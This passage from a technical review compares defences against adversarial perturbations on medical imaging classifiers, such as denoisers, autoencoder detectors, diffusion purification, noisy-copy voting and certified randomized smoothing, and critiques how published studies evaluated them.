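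The U-Net estimates the perturbation, so it only has to learn the correction, whereas the autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole photograph. If the estimate is zero, the image passes through unchanged. Accuracy on unattacked photographs was 75.3% with the U-Net, only 1.4 percentage points lower than without it.

### Why a small pixel error can leave the answer wrong

By the pixel loss, the U-Net was also much better at denoising attacked images, but the classifier's predictions did not improve correspondingly. Liao and colleagues computed the table's direct attacks on Inception v3 and its transfer attacks on Inception v4, a related network they had kept out of training. They call the direct attacks white-box but acknowledge in a footnote that these attacks are oblivious.

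| | No denoiser | Autoencoder | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error, direct attack at 4/255 | 0.0177 | 0.0359 | 0.0140 |
| Pixel error, direct attack at 16/255 | 0.0437 | 0.0360 | 0.0164 |
| Accuracy (%), direct attack at 4/255 | 14.5 | 51.4 | 20.0 |
| Accuracy (%), direct attack at 16/255 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| Accuracy (%), transfer attack at 4/255 | 61.2 | 55.9 | 67.5 |
| Accuracy (%), transfer attack at 16/255 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 55.7 |

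Under the direct attack at 16/255, the U-Net cut the pixel error by 62%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-Net, but accuracy was 36.7%. At 4/255, the autoencoder's output was about twice as far from the clean photograph as the attacked image was, yet accuracy rose from 14.5% to 51.4%.

The pixel loss measures the size of the errors but not their direction. Suppose again that a model's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, this time over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 greyscale scan, with weights of plus or minus 0.001. If a denoiser leaves half a grey level of the perturbation at every pixel, with the same sign as that pixel's weight, the score shifts by $50{,}176 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 \approx 25$. If a second denoiser removes the perturbation completely but adds an error of 2 grey levels at every pixel, with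 random signs, most of those errors cancel and the score typically shifts by about $0.001 \times 2 \times \sqrt{50{,}176} \approx 0.45$. The pixel loss is four times higher for the second denoiser, although the score shifts only about a fiftieth as much.

Liao and colleagues found that the perturbation left after denoising grows as it passes through a network's layers. They compared the network's internal values for the denoised and clean versions of each image at each layer. A small difference at the input became large near the output, an effect they call error amplification.

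The U-Net did better against the transfer attacks, raising accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7% at 16/255. A perturbation computed on another network is less closely tailored to Inception v3, so weakening the perturbation may be enough to restore the right answer.

### Comparing the model's responses instead of the pixels

Liao and colleagues' solution was to keep the U-Net and change the loss. Their representation-guided denoiser passes both the clean image and the denoised image through the classifier and compares the results at a chosen layer $l$:

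$$L_{\text{rep}} = \| f_l(x) - f_l(x') \| .$$

Here $f_l(x)$ stands for the values that layer $l$ of the classifier computes from image $x$. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Training works backwards from the difference at layer $l$, through the classifier's earlier layers, to the denoiser's output pixels, and then adjusts the denoiser. Training now penalizes an error more heavily the more the classifier would amplify it.

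The developer can use the last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse map of the features the classifier has detected in the image, or the logits, which are the raw scores for each class before the classifier converts them to probabilities. Neither version needs labels, because the target is the classifier's response to the clean image. The developer can also train the denoiser on the classification loss, which requires the correct label for each image.

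A denoiser trained this way won a defence competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, but *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) describes later attacks that defeated it on natural images. Liao and colleagues also reported that a denoiser guided by one classifier could protect others.

A hospital may be unable to use the new loss, because calculating it requires gradients from inside the classifier and a vendor may not release the weights. The loss also places few limits on the image. A classifier with three classes has three logits, so the denoiser's output can match all three and still differ visibly from the original scan at thousands of pixels.

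### COVID-19 X-rays and a second classifier

Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, tested this approach on a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no disease. Their images came from COVIDx, a public collection that had only about 1,600 COVID-19 X-rays at the time. They flipped and rotated these to make 4,000, and used 4,000 images from each of the other two classes.

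They used two classifiers, VGG-19 and COVID-Net. VGG-19 is a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, which they retrained on the X-rays. COVID-Net has a different architecture, which other researchers had designed for this task. They computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on VGG-19, with budgets drawn at random between 0.8 and 8, presumably in grey levels, and gave the same attacked images to both classifiers.

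The attacks reduced VGG-19's accuracy from 91% to 8%, though the paper elsewhere gives its accuracy on clean images as 88%. COVID-Net's accuracy fell less, from 87% to 64% under FGSM and 67% under PGD, because the attacks had to transfer from another model.

Next they trained three U-Net denoisers on the attacked images. One used the pixel loss, one used a loss comparing VGG-19's logits, and one used the sum of both. The table gives percentage accuracy. The paper gives one figure per denoiser and does not separate FGSM from PGD.

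| | VGG-19 | COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no denoiser | 91 | 87 |
| Attack, no denoiser | 8 | 64 |
| Attack, pixel loss | 8 | 64 |
| Attack, logit loss | 82 | 33 |
| Attack, both losses | 76 | 38 |

The pixel-loss denoiser made no difference to either classifier. Kansal and colleagues explain that the perturbation was too small for the pixel loss to guide training. An attacked image is already within 8 grey levels of its clean version at every pixel, so a denoiser can achieve a low loss by returning it almost unchanged. Their sample outputs fit this explanation, since the denoised images look the same as the originals.

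The logit loss restored most of VGG-19's accuracy, but the denoised X-rays looked noticeably different from the originals. Adding the pixel loss brought the images closer to the originals but lowered accuracy by six percentage points.

On COVID-Net, the logit-loss denoiser did more harm than the attack. It cut accuracy from 64% to 33%, which is what guessing would achieve with three equally common classes. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that it finds with the share of its positive calls that are right, was 0.00 for COVID-19, 0.00 for pneumonia and 0.50 for no disease. A model that labelled every image as healthy would get the same accuracy and F1 scores on a test set with equal numbers in each class, so COVID-Net appears to have missed every sick patient.

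With the combined loss, COVID-Net made the opposite mistake. Its F1 score dropped to 0.02 for healthy patients and was 0.52 for COVID-19. Both denoisers had learned changes that moved VGG-19's logits in the right direction, but COVID-Net responded differently to those changes. Kansal and colleagues conclude that the denoiser had become highly dependent on the classifier used in training.

This result contradicts the transfer that Liao and colleagues reported on everyday photographs. Part of the reason may be that ImageNet classifiers have a thousand classes, and matching a thousand logits constrains the image far more than matching three. Liao and colleagues also trained on attacks from three networks, while Kansal and colleagues used attacks from one. Neither group varied these factors separately, so the explanation is uncertain.

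Kansal and colleagues call the VGG-19 results white-box and the COVID-Net results black-box, but their definitions are unusual. They call a defence white-box if the denoiser protects the same classifier that guided its training, and black-box if it protects another one, regardless of whether the attacker knows about the denoiser. In this experiment the attacker did not know about it, because the researchers computed every perturbation on VGG-19 alone and applied the denoiser afterwards. The 82% is therefore robust accuracy against an oblivious attack, and an adaptive attack could give a much lower figure.

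The paper does not report accuracy on clean images passed through any of the three denoisers. This matters because the logit-loss denoiser visibly changes the X-rays, and almost every image it received in a hospital would be clean. If it also made COVID-Net label clean X-rays as healthy, it would cause missed diagnoses even without an attack.

A hospital that runs two classifiers on the same X-rays might need a separate denoiser for each. Even with one classifier, the hospital would have to retest the denoiser whenever the vendor updated the classifier, since the new version could respond differently to the denoised images.

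### Dependence on the training attacks

Kansal and colleagues tested their denoisers on the same two kinds of attack they were trained on, computed on the same classifier with budgets from the same range. Their 82% is therefore close to a best case. They could have measured performance on unfamiliar attacks by training on FGSM alone and testing on PGD, or by training on small budgets and testing on larger ones.

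Liao and colleagues also tested their denoiser on perturbations from Inception v4, a network it had not encountered in training, and found that it helped. However, they generated these perturbations with FGSM and its four-step version, both of which they had used to make training images.

Some developers avoid the problem by training only on clean images. The network learns what normal scans look like, and they hope it will reproduce the scan without the perturbation. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, tried this on chest X-rays of children aged one to five. The classifiers had to distinguish bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and healthy lungs. The autoencoder trained on 3,000 clean X-rays, each used as both input and target, with a loss based on squared pixel differences.

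In tests, FGSM and PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of three classifiers from 82.6–86% to 28–38%. With the autoencoder, accuracy under attack was 31–49%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The autoencoder's design may explain part of this poor result. After two reductions in resolution, its encoder holds 32 maps of 56 by 56 values, or 100,352 numbers. The X-ray has only 50,176 pixels, so the network is not forced to discard any information. The reconstructions were also inaccurate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the validation error of 0.0173 corresponds to a typical error of about 34 grey levels, which is larger than four of the five perturbation budgets in the study.

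The classifiers' scores also raise doubts about the experiment. VGG-19's accuracy under FGSM was 38% at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, and 37% at 0.4, about 102 grey levels. A real attack should lower accuracy more when its budget is 400 times larger. In another table, Ashraf and colleagues give VGG-19 a weighted recall of 0.38 on clean images. Weighted recall equals accuracy, so this contradicts the 84% they list for it elsewhere. Something other than the perturbations may have lowered the scores, which would make the autoencoder's gains hard to interpret. Ashraf and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images passed through the autoencoder.

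### A denoiser for segmentation

Segmentation depends on exact boundaries, so if a denoiser shifts the edge of a tumour by two pixels, the outline will be wrong, even though a classifier may still give the same answer.

Le and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient Defending Mechanism Against Image Attacking on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, put a trained defender in front of the segmentation model. It has the general layout of a U-Net and has to work on both clean and attacked images. They describe it as the first use of a Transformer to protect segmentation models. A Transformer can also be U-shaped, and the paper cites one such network, Uformer, which restores damaged images. Transformers compare distant parts of an image directly, whereas each layer of an ordinary U-Net combines only neighbouring values.

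The attacks included iterative FGSM and dense adversary generation, which tries to change the labels of many pixels at once. Le and colleagues claim high scores on several medical benchmarks and better results than competing methods. Their abstract gives no scores for clean or attacked images, so readers cannot use it to judge how much the defence reduces performance on clean scans. They also do not state there whether any attacker took the defender into account.

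### Detecting attacks on brain MRI

In *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2024) used a U-Net-based autoencoder to detect attacked images rather than repair them. They used 86,437 brain MRI images from OASIS, a public collection, in four classes from no dementia to moderate dementia. The largest class had 67,222 images and the smallest had 488, so they resampled the images to balance the classes.

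The method computes the Fourier transform of each scan, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns. A perturbation too faint to see in the scan may show up in the transform as unusual strength in certain patterns. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the transforms of clean scans, so it should reproduce the transform of an attacked scan less accurately. If the error exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the scan from the classifier.

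Skip connections help a U-Net denoiser, but in this design they could carry the perturbation around the middle of the network and make an attacked scan easy to reproduce. Najafi and colleagues describe a decoder that uses learned upsampling instead.

In the tests, 37% of the images were clean and the rest were divided equally among seven attacks. Three were FGSM, PGD and BIM, and the other four altered wave patterns or wavelet layers instead of individual pixels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four classifiers, with a detector that was trained on squared error and flagged scans by their reconstruction error.

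| Classifier | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | With detector, 4/255 | With detector, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 97.95 | 41.87 | 40.09 | 97.49 | 97.04 |
| Inception v3 | 91.33 | 52.14 | 48.76 | 86.02 | 87.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.70 | 51.57 | 47.05 | 91.17 | 91.18 |
| VGG-16 | 91.08 | 61.75 | 44.25 | 78.87 | 85.69 |

These scores probably don't measure the same thing as the other autoencoder's, though they look far better. The paper describes them as both accuracy under attack and detection results. None of them exceeds the same classifier's clean accuracy, and with a different training loss the small network scored 97.95%, exactly its clean accuracy. This would make sense if Najafi and colleagues counted only the scans that the detector let through. In that case, a detector that stopped every attacked scan would return each classifier to its clean accuracy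 but leave 63% of the test scans without a diagnosis.

The undefended scores may also be inflated. If Najafi and colleagues measured them on the same mixture of clean and attacked images, the clean images would account for about 35 of ResNet-50's 51.57 percentage points at 4/255, and its accuracy on the attacked images alone would be about 26%.

They do not report how many clean scans the detector withholds, the drawback a hospital would notice most. If the threshold wrongly flagged 5% of clean scans, staff would have to handle 50 false alarms for every 1,000 clean scans.

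The choice of threshold signal also mattered. Najafi and colleagues tried two alternatives, one based on distances in the encoder's internal representation and one based on distances in the decoder's output. With the same training loss, both gave ResNet-50 an accuracy of about 53% under perturbations of 4/255, barely above its 51.57% without a defence.

Because the autoencoder is trained on clean scans, it does not depend on a particular attack. However, an image unlike those scans, such as one from a different scanner or with an unusual lesion, could produce a large reconstruction error and trigger an alarm.

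### Purification with generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In purification, a developer uses the generator to reconstruct a realistic version of the attacked scan. Real scans rarely contain adversarial perturbations, so a reconstruction that looks real should not contain them either.

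The discriminator counters the blurring caused by the pixel loss. When several clean images are plausible, a network trained on squared error tends to return their blurred average. A discriminator would reject a blurred scan, so the generator has to produce sharp detail. In medical images, however, that detail can be wrong. A generator trained mostly on healthy lungs could replace a small nodule with realistic healthy tissue, and neither the discriminator nor a radiologist looking at the output would have grounds to reject it. GANs are also difficult to train, and a poorly trained generator makes poor reconstructions.

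In *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of generative model and proposed a GAN for this purpose, AdvPurify-GAN. They describe their work as the first to apply adversarial purification to medical images. That claim holds only if purification is defined as requiring a generative model, because the denoiser that Kansal and colleagues tested four years earlier does the same job without one.

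Zhang and colleagues say that AdvPurify-GAN compares favourably with adversarial training and other purification methods on several datasets under "standard attacks". In the abstract, they don't give accuracy on clean or attacked images or specify whether the attacks were adaptive. An attacker who knows that a defence uses a GAN can often include it in the gradient calculation, because the generator is a neural network. Calculating gradients through a diffusion model, another type of generative model, takes more computation because the model reconstructs the image over many steps.

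## Adding noise and removing it again

Another group of defences adds random noise to the scan, often much stronger than the perturbation, and then tries to remove both. Some make thousands of noisy copies and take a majority vote on the diagnosis. Others add noise once and reconstruct the scan with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps.

### Why extra noise can help

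If a model's score were a weighted sum of pixel values, adding noise would be almost useless, because random changes mostly cancel while the perturbation's changes add up. In a 224 by 224 greyscale scan with weights of equal size, a perturbation of 2 grey levels would shift the score as much as noise with a standard deviation of $2 \times \sqrt{50{,}176} = 448$ grey levels, and the scale has only 256. Averaging over many noisy copies would not help, because the noise would cancel and the perturbation's shift would remain.

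Real networks are only roughly linear. In *MedRDF*, Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) argue that long training bends the boundary between diagnoses and leaves small pockets of wrong answers, surrounded by images that the model classifies correctly. An attack searches for one of these pockets. Adding random noise moves the image in an arbitrary direction, usually taking it out of the pocket and back to the correct diagnosis.

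A denoiser that estimates each pixel from its surroundings will also tend to drop a change of 2 grey levels at a single pixel, because the change is unrecognisable under added noise of 40 grey levels. The perturbation is still detectable across the whole image, however. Anyone who knew the pattern could compare it with the noisy scan at all 50,176 pixels and add up the matches, and the total would be about eleven times the typical contribution of the noise. Denoisers do not make this comparison, but an attacker who knows the denoiser can look for patterns that it fails to remove.

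### Voting on noisy copies

MedRDF protects a finished diagnostic model without retraining it:

1. The software makes 10,000 copies of the scan and adds fresh random noise to each. Xu and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, Poisson noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.
2. It denoises every copy with a Gaussian blur or a median filter.
3. The diagnostic model labels each denoised copy.
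4. The most frequent label becomes the diagnosis, unless its lead over the runner-up is too small.

The software uses a statistical test to decide whether the lead is large enough. It calculates how often a lead that large would occur if the top two labels were equally likely, and gives no diagnosis if the answer is more than 1 in 1,000. When two labels share all 10,000 votes, the winner needs about 5,165. The test protects against an unlucky draw of noise, but if an attacker's perturbation makes the wrong label more likely on noisy copies, that label will pass the test.

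The size of the lead also gives a measure of confidence, which Xu and colleagues call the Robust Metric:

$$\mathrm{RM} = \frac{K\,(n_A - n_B)}{n}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible diagnoses, $n$ the number of copies, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the votes for the top two labels. Suppose there are 7,000 votes for COVID-19, 2,000 for viral pneumonia and 1,000 for no disease. The metric is $3 \times 5{,}000 / 10{,}000 = 1.5$. For three diagnoses, Xu and colleagues suggest that a doctor re-examine any scan that scores below 1. At a score of 1, the top label leads by one third of the votes, so it has at least five ninths of them.

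The experiments used a public collection of 3,886 chest X-rays, with about a tenth of them as the test set. The table gives percentage accuracy for salt-and-pepper noise at a level of 0.1, under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. AG-Sononet-16 is a network that other researchers designed for fetal ultrasound.

| | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD | AG-Sononet-16, clean | AG-Sononet-16, PGD |
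|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.4 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 |
| Median filter only | 94.4 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 3.0 |
| Noise and vote, no filter | 65.4 | 26.2 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Noise, median filter and vote | 91.2 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 |

The median filter alone did almost nothing. Noise alone protected ResNet-50, which fits the account of small pockets, but AG-Sononet-16 could not tolerate the noise and performed no better than chance. Combining the noise with the filter worked well for all three networks. The noise probably changes which pixel is the median in each filter window, so the perturbation is rearranged differently in every copy. The combination lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for ResNet-18 and 6.4 for AG-Sononet-16.

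The confidence measure caught most mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' test of ResNet-50 with Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise, the vote was confidently wrong on only 1.4% of unattacked X-rays. Another 7.2% were wrong but scored below 1, so a doctor who followed the rule would have re-examined them. A further 0.6% were correct but also scored below 1. The proportions were similar under attack, so a low score marks a doubtful diagnosis but does little to show whether anyone has altered the scan.

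Xu and colleagues call the attacks white-box, but they describe computing the perturbations on the diagnostic model and do not mention including the defence's noise, filter or vote. Some of their results also point to an oblivious attack, because accuracy was higher under attack than without one. An attacker who could see the whole pipeline would never do worse than by leaving the image unchanged. On small images of skin lesions, ResNet-50 with the full defence classified 68.7% correctly without an attack and 78.5% under a 7-step PGD attack. With stronger salt-and-pepper noise, its accuracy on X-rays rose from 77.4% without an attack to 89.4% at a budget of 16/255.

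Xu and colleagues also report that MedRDF outperformed adversarial training, which reached at most 75.4% with ResNet-18 on the same X-rays. The comparison gives MedRDF an advantage because the attacks on it apparently targeted only part of the defence, whereas an attack on an adversarially trained network targets all of it.

Reducing the number of copies in the vote from 10,000 to 100 cut the time per X-ray from 3.8 seconds to a tenth of a second, while accuracy under 7-step PGD fell only from 93.2% to 92.2%.

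### From a vote to a certificate

If the noise is Gaussian, a similar vote can provide a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any perturbation can change the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proposed this method. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

Here the size of a perturbation $\delta$ is its Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, instead of the largest change to one pixel. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, A and B, and the model labels a noisy copy of scan $x$ as A with probability $p$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and the attacker adds a perturbation with norm $r$.

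1. Many different models would label a share $p$ of the noisy copies as A. The one that an attacker can upset most easily has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with B on the side towards which the perturbation moves the scan. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other model is worse.
2. For this model, only the part of the noise that points along $\delta$ matters. Call it $u$. It follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model answers A whenever $u$ is below some threshold $c$. The probability of A is $p$, so $c = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of normally distributed values lie. For $p = 0.9$ it is 1.28.
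3. The perturbation adds $r$ to $u$, so the model now answers A only if $u + r < c$. The probability of this is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$.
4. Diagnosis A keeps its majority as long as this probability exceeds one half, which requires $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ is about 64 grey levels, and with $p = 0.9$ the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. A change of 2/255 at every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale scan has a norm of $224 \times 2/255 \approx 1.76$, more than five times the radius, so the certificate does not cover it. The certificate does cover a change of just over a third of a grey level at every pixel, or of two grey levels at about 3% of the pixels.

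Using more copies increases the certified radius only slightly. The software estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower bound. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, and the radius is 0.80. Certifying a radius of 1.76 with the same noise would take nearly seven trillion copies, all with the same label. The alternative is to add more noise, but at $p = 0.9$ that radius would require a standard deviation of about 350 grey levels, and few models could recognise a disease through that much noise.

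A certificate guarantees that the diagnosis will stay the same, up to the stated confidence. It doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is correct.

### Certified outlines of organs

In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied randomised smoothing to networks that outline organs and lesions, which they describe as a first in medical imaging. Their software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image 100 times, denoises each copy and runs the network to label every pixel. It certifies a pixel's label only if a statistical test, corrected for the number of pixels tested, indicates that at least 75% of noisy copies would give that label. Otherwise it abstains. The 75% threshold sets the certified radius, the size of perturbation the guarantee covers, at $\sigma \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, or about $0.67\sigma$.

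Laousy and colleagues used a diffusion model that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs as their denoiser. It removed the noise in a single step and did better than their own U-Nets, which they had trained to denoise chest X-rays. The table gives certified Dice scores for ResUNet++, a network for outlining structures, on 247 chest X-rays. The first row gives the ordinary Dice score, without noise or a certificate.

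| Noise ($\sigma$) | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The outlines of the lungs and heart survived even the strongest noise, but the clavicles, the smallest structures in the test, were mostly lost. Many nodules and fractures are even smaller. The scores are also somewhat inflated because Laousy and colleagues exclude the pixels on which the software abstained, and at high noise those pixels clustered around the clavicles.

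An earlier method, SegCertify, scored only 0.07 for the lungs at the strongest noise. It relies on a segmentation network trained on noisy images, and Laousy and colleagues trained that network only at a noise level of 0.25, which put SegCertify at a disadvantage. At 0.25, it scored slightly higher than their method. However, training on noise lowered the network's score on unaltered X-rays to 0.91 for the lungs and 0.84 for the clavicles.

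Results also varied with the type of image. At a noise level of 0.50, the certified Dice score was 0.83 for skin lesions but 0.45 for polyps in colonoscopy images.

The X-rays measured 512 by 512 pixels, so a change of 2/255 at every pixel has an L2 norm of about 4.0. The largest radius in the table, 0.67, is a sixth of that and covers a change of only a third of a grey level at every pixel, which no viewer could see.

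### Diffusion purification

DiffPure adds noise to an image once and removes it gradually, without a vote or a certificate. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for everyday photographs. To train a diffusion model, a developer adds known amounts of noise to clean images and teaches a network to estimate the noise. Training doesn't require attacked images or diagnoses, so the purifier isn't tied to a particular attack or classifier.

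Time $t$ runs from 0, the original image, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure moves the attacked image $x_a$ forward to a chosen time $t^*$ in one calculation:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{a(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-a(t^*)}\;z, \qquad a(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds\right).$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the schedule $\beta$ sets how quickly the noise builds up. The image fades slightly as the noise grows, because $a(t)$ falls from 1 towards 0.

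The reverse process starts from this noisy image and follows the equation

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta(t)\,\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\;d\bar{w}$$

backwards from $t^*$ to 0. The trained network supplies $s_\theta(x,t)$, an estimate of the direction in which the pixels should change to make the image more probable at that noise level. At each small step, the software moves the pixels in that direction and adds a little fresh noise, represented by $d\bar{w}$. The diagnostic model then reads the result.

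Nie and colleagues measured 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with $t^* = 0.1$ and a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with $t^* = 0.15$, a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, they measured 67.79% and 40.93%. Their adaptive attacks calculated gradients through the whole reverse process, but later, stronger attacks gave lower figures. *ADBM* (2024), for example, reports 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure.

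The randomness of the reverse process accounts for much of the measured robustness. When Nie and colleagues used a version that adds no fresh noise during this process, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose by almost two percentage points. Fresh noise may remove more of the perturbation, or it may just make the gradients harder for an attacker to estimate, a problem the attacker can overcome by averaging over many runs.

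Some newer purifiers are designed to stop attackers from computing gradients through them. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a blurring step that gradients cannot pass through, and attributes a significant part of the gain in robust accuracy to this step. An attacker could substitute an ordinary, differentiable blur when computing the gradients, which may remove that part of the gain.

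### How much noise to add

Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically harder to tell apart as $t^*$ increases. This favours a large $t^*$, but too much noise also erases the features that decide the diagnosis. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$, which holds with high probability:

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\,C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds.$$

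The constant $C_\delta$ grows with the number of pixels, and $C_s$ limits how strongly the network can change them. Both terms on the right grow with $t^*$, while the perturbation's norm stays the same. The bound is therefore lowest at $t^* = 0$, which means leaving the image unchanged. It describes the possible damage from purification, but the evidence that purification brings the image closer to the original comes from experiments.

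The size of the noise in grey levels depends on the schedule. *MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear schedule for medical scans, with 1,000 steps and $\beta$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. Over the first 100 steps, which correspond to $t^* = 0.1$, the product of the factors $1-\beta$ is about 0.897. The noise then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.897} \approx 0.32$, or about 41 grey levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $t^*$.

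| $t^*$ | Steps | Noise (grey levels) | Image contrast that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 40 | 18 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 41 | 95% |
| 0.15 | 150 | 59 | 89% |

At $t^* = 0.1$, a perturbation of 2 grey levels shrinks to 1.9, about a twentieth of the noise at each pixel. The contrast of a faint nodule 10 grey levels brighter than the surrounding tissue shrinks to 9.5, which is also well below the noise at any one pixel. If the nodule is 20 pixels across, it covers about 314 pixels, and averaging over them reduces the noise to about 2.3 grey levels, so the nodule stands out clearly and should survive. For a dot of 3 by 3 pixels, averaging reduces the noise only to about 14 grey levels, which is more than the dot's contrast. The diffusion model then has to fill in that spot from its surroundings, and it may leave the dot out because most of the scans in its training set will have had none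 there.

In tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, vary the amount of noise across the image because, they argue, uniform noise damages normal pixels. They report large gains over most existing defences on three datasets. Such a method would need care in medical scans, because if it put the heaviest noise on the areas that most influence the classifier, that noise would often fall on the lesion.

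### Lymph-node slides

Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, tested diffusion purification on PatchCamelyon, a collection of small images of lymph node tissue. The task is to determine whether an image contains metastatic cancer. They trained a diffusion model on about 30,000 images, which took a couple of hours on one graphics processor, and placed it in front of a ResNet-101 classifier.

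In tests by Ankile and colleagues, a PGD attack at 2/255 reduced a classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6% on 1,000 images. Adding noise without removing it raised accuracy under attack to 58% but lowered clean accuracy to 66%. Diffusion purification raised accuracy under attack to 75% and kept clean accuracy close to the original 87%. They also tried adversarial training, but six of the seven networks did no better than guessing. The seventh, a GoogLeNet, reached 70% on clean images and 57% under attack.

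They chose $t^* = 0.04$ from a wide range that gave similar results. With the schedule above, this value would add noise of about 18 grey levels. Accuracy began to drop once $t^*$ exceeded 0.20.

Ankile and colleagues describe their attack as adaptive, but their formula maximises the classifier's loss on $x+\delta$ and contains no purification step. The attack therefore appears to have been oblivious to the defence, so the 75% is probably too high.

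The paper also shows a purified slide with circles around details that differ from the original. In this dataset, a single pixel of tumour in the central 32 by 32 region makes the label positive, so losing a small detail could in principle change the correct answer. Clean accuracy remained high, which suggests that this was rare in the test images, perhaps because most positive images contain more tumour than the minimum.

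### Purifying only suspicious scans

A hospital could limit the damage by purifying only the scans that look attacked. MedFedPure does this for models that several hospitals train together through federated learning, exchanging weights but keeping their scans private. Karami and colleagues tested it on Br35H, a set of 3,000 brain MRI scans with and without tumours.

The detector is a masked autoencoder. During training, it divides each clean scan into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, hides about three quarters of them and learns to reconstruct them from the rest. As with Najafi and colleagues' detector, a poor reconstruction suggests an attack. The detector scores each scan by the squared difference between the scan and its reconstruction, averaged over the patches. Scans with high scores go to a diffusion purifier, which adds and removes more noise the higher the score. The other scans go straight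 to the classifier.

This design makes the loss of clean accuracy proportional to the false-alarm rate. Let $\varphi$ be the share of clean scans that the detector wrongly flags, and let $d$ be the fall in accuracy that purification causes on those scans. Clean scans that pass the detector are unchanged, so

$$\text{loss of clean accuracy} = \varphi \times d .$$

Suppose purification lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on the clean scans it processes. A hospital that purified every scan would lose 100 correct diagnoses per 1,000 clean scans. If it purified only the scans flagged by a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would lose 5. A stricter detection threshold reduces this loss further but lets more attacked scans through without purification.

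Karami and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. Their rule flags the 18% of Br35H scans with the highest scores, rather than using a fixed threshold. If a hospital applied this rule in a week without attacks, it would purify 180 of every 1,000 scans, all of them clean. With the 10-point drop assumed above, it would lose 18 correct diagnoses. $d$ may also be larger for flagged scans than for typical ones, because the detector picks out the scans that least resemble its training data.

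| Br35H brain MRI | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| pFedDef | 98.33 | 49.50 |
| MedFedPure | 97.67 | 87.33 |

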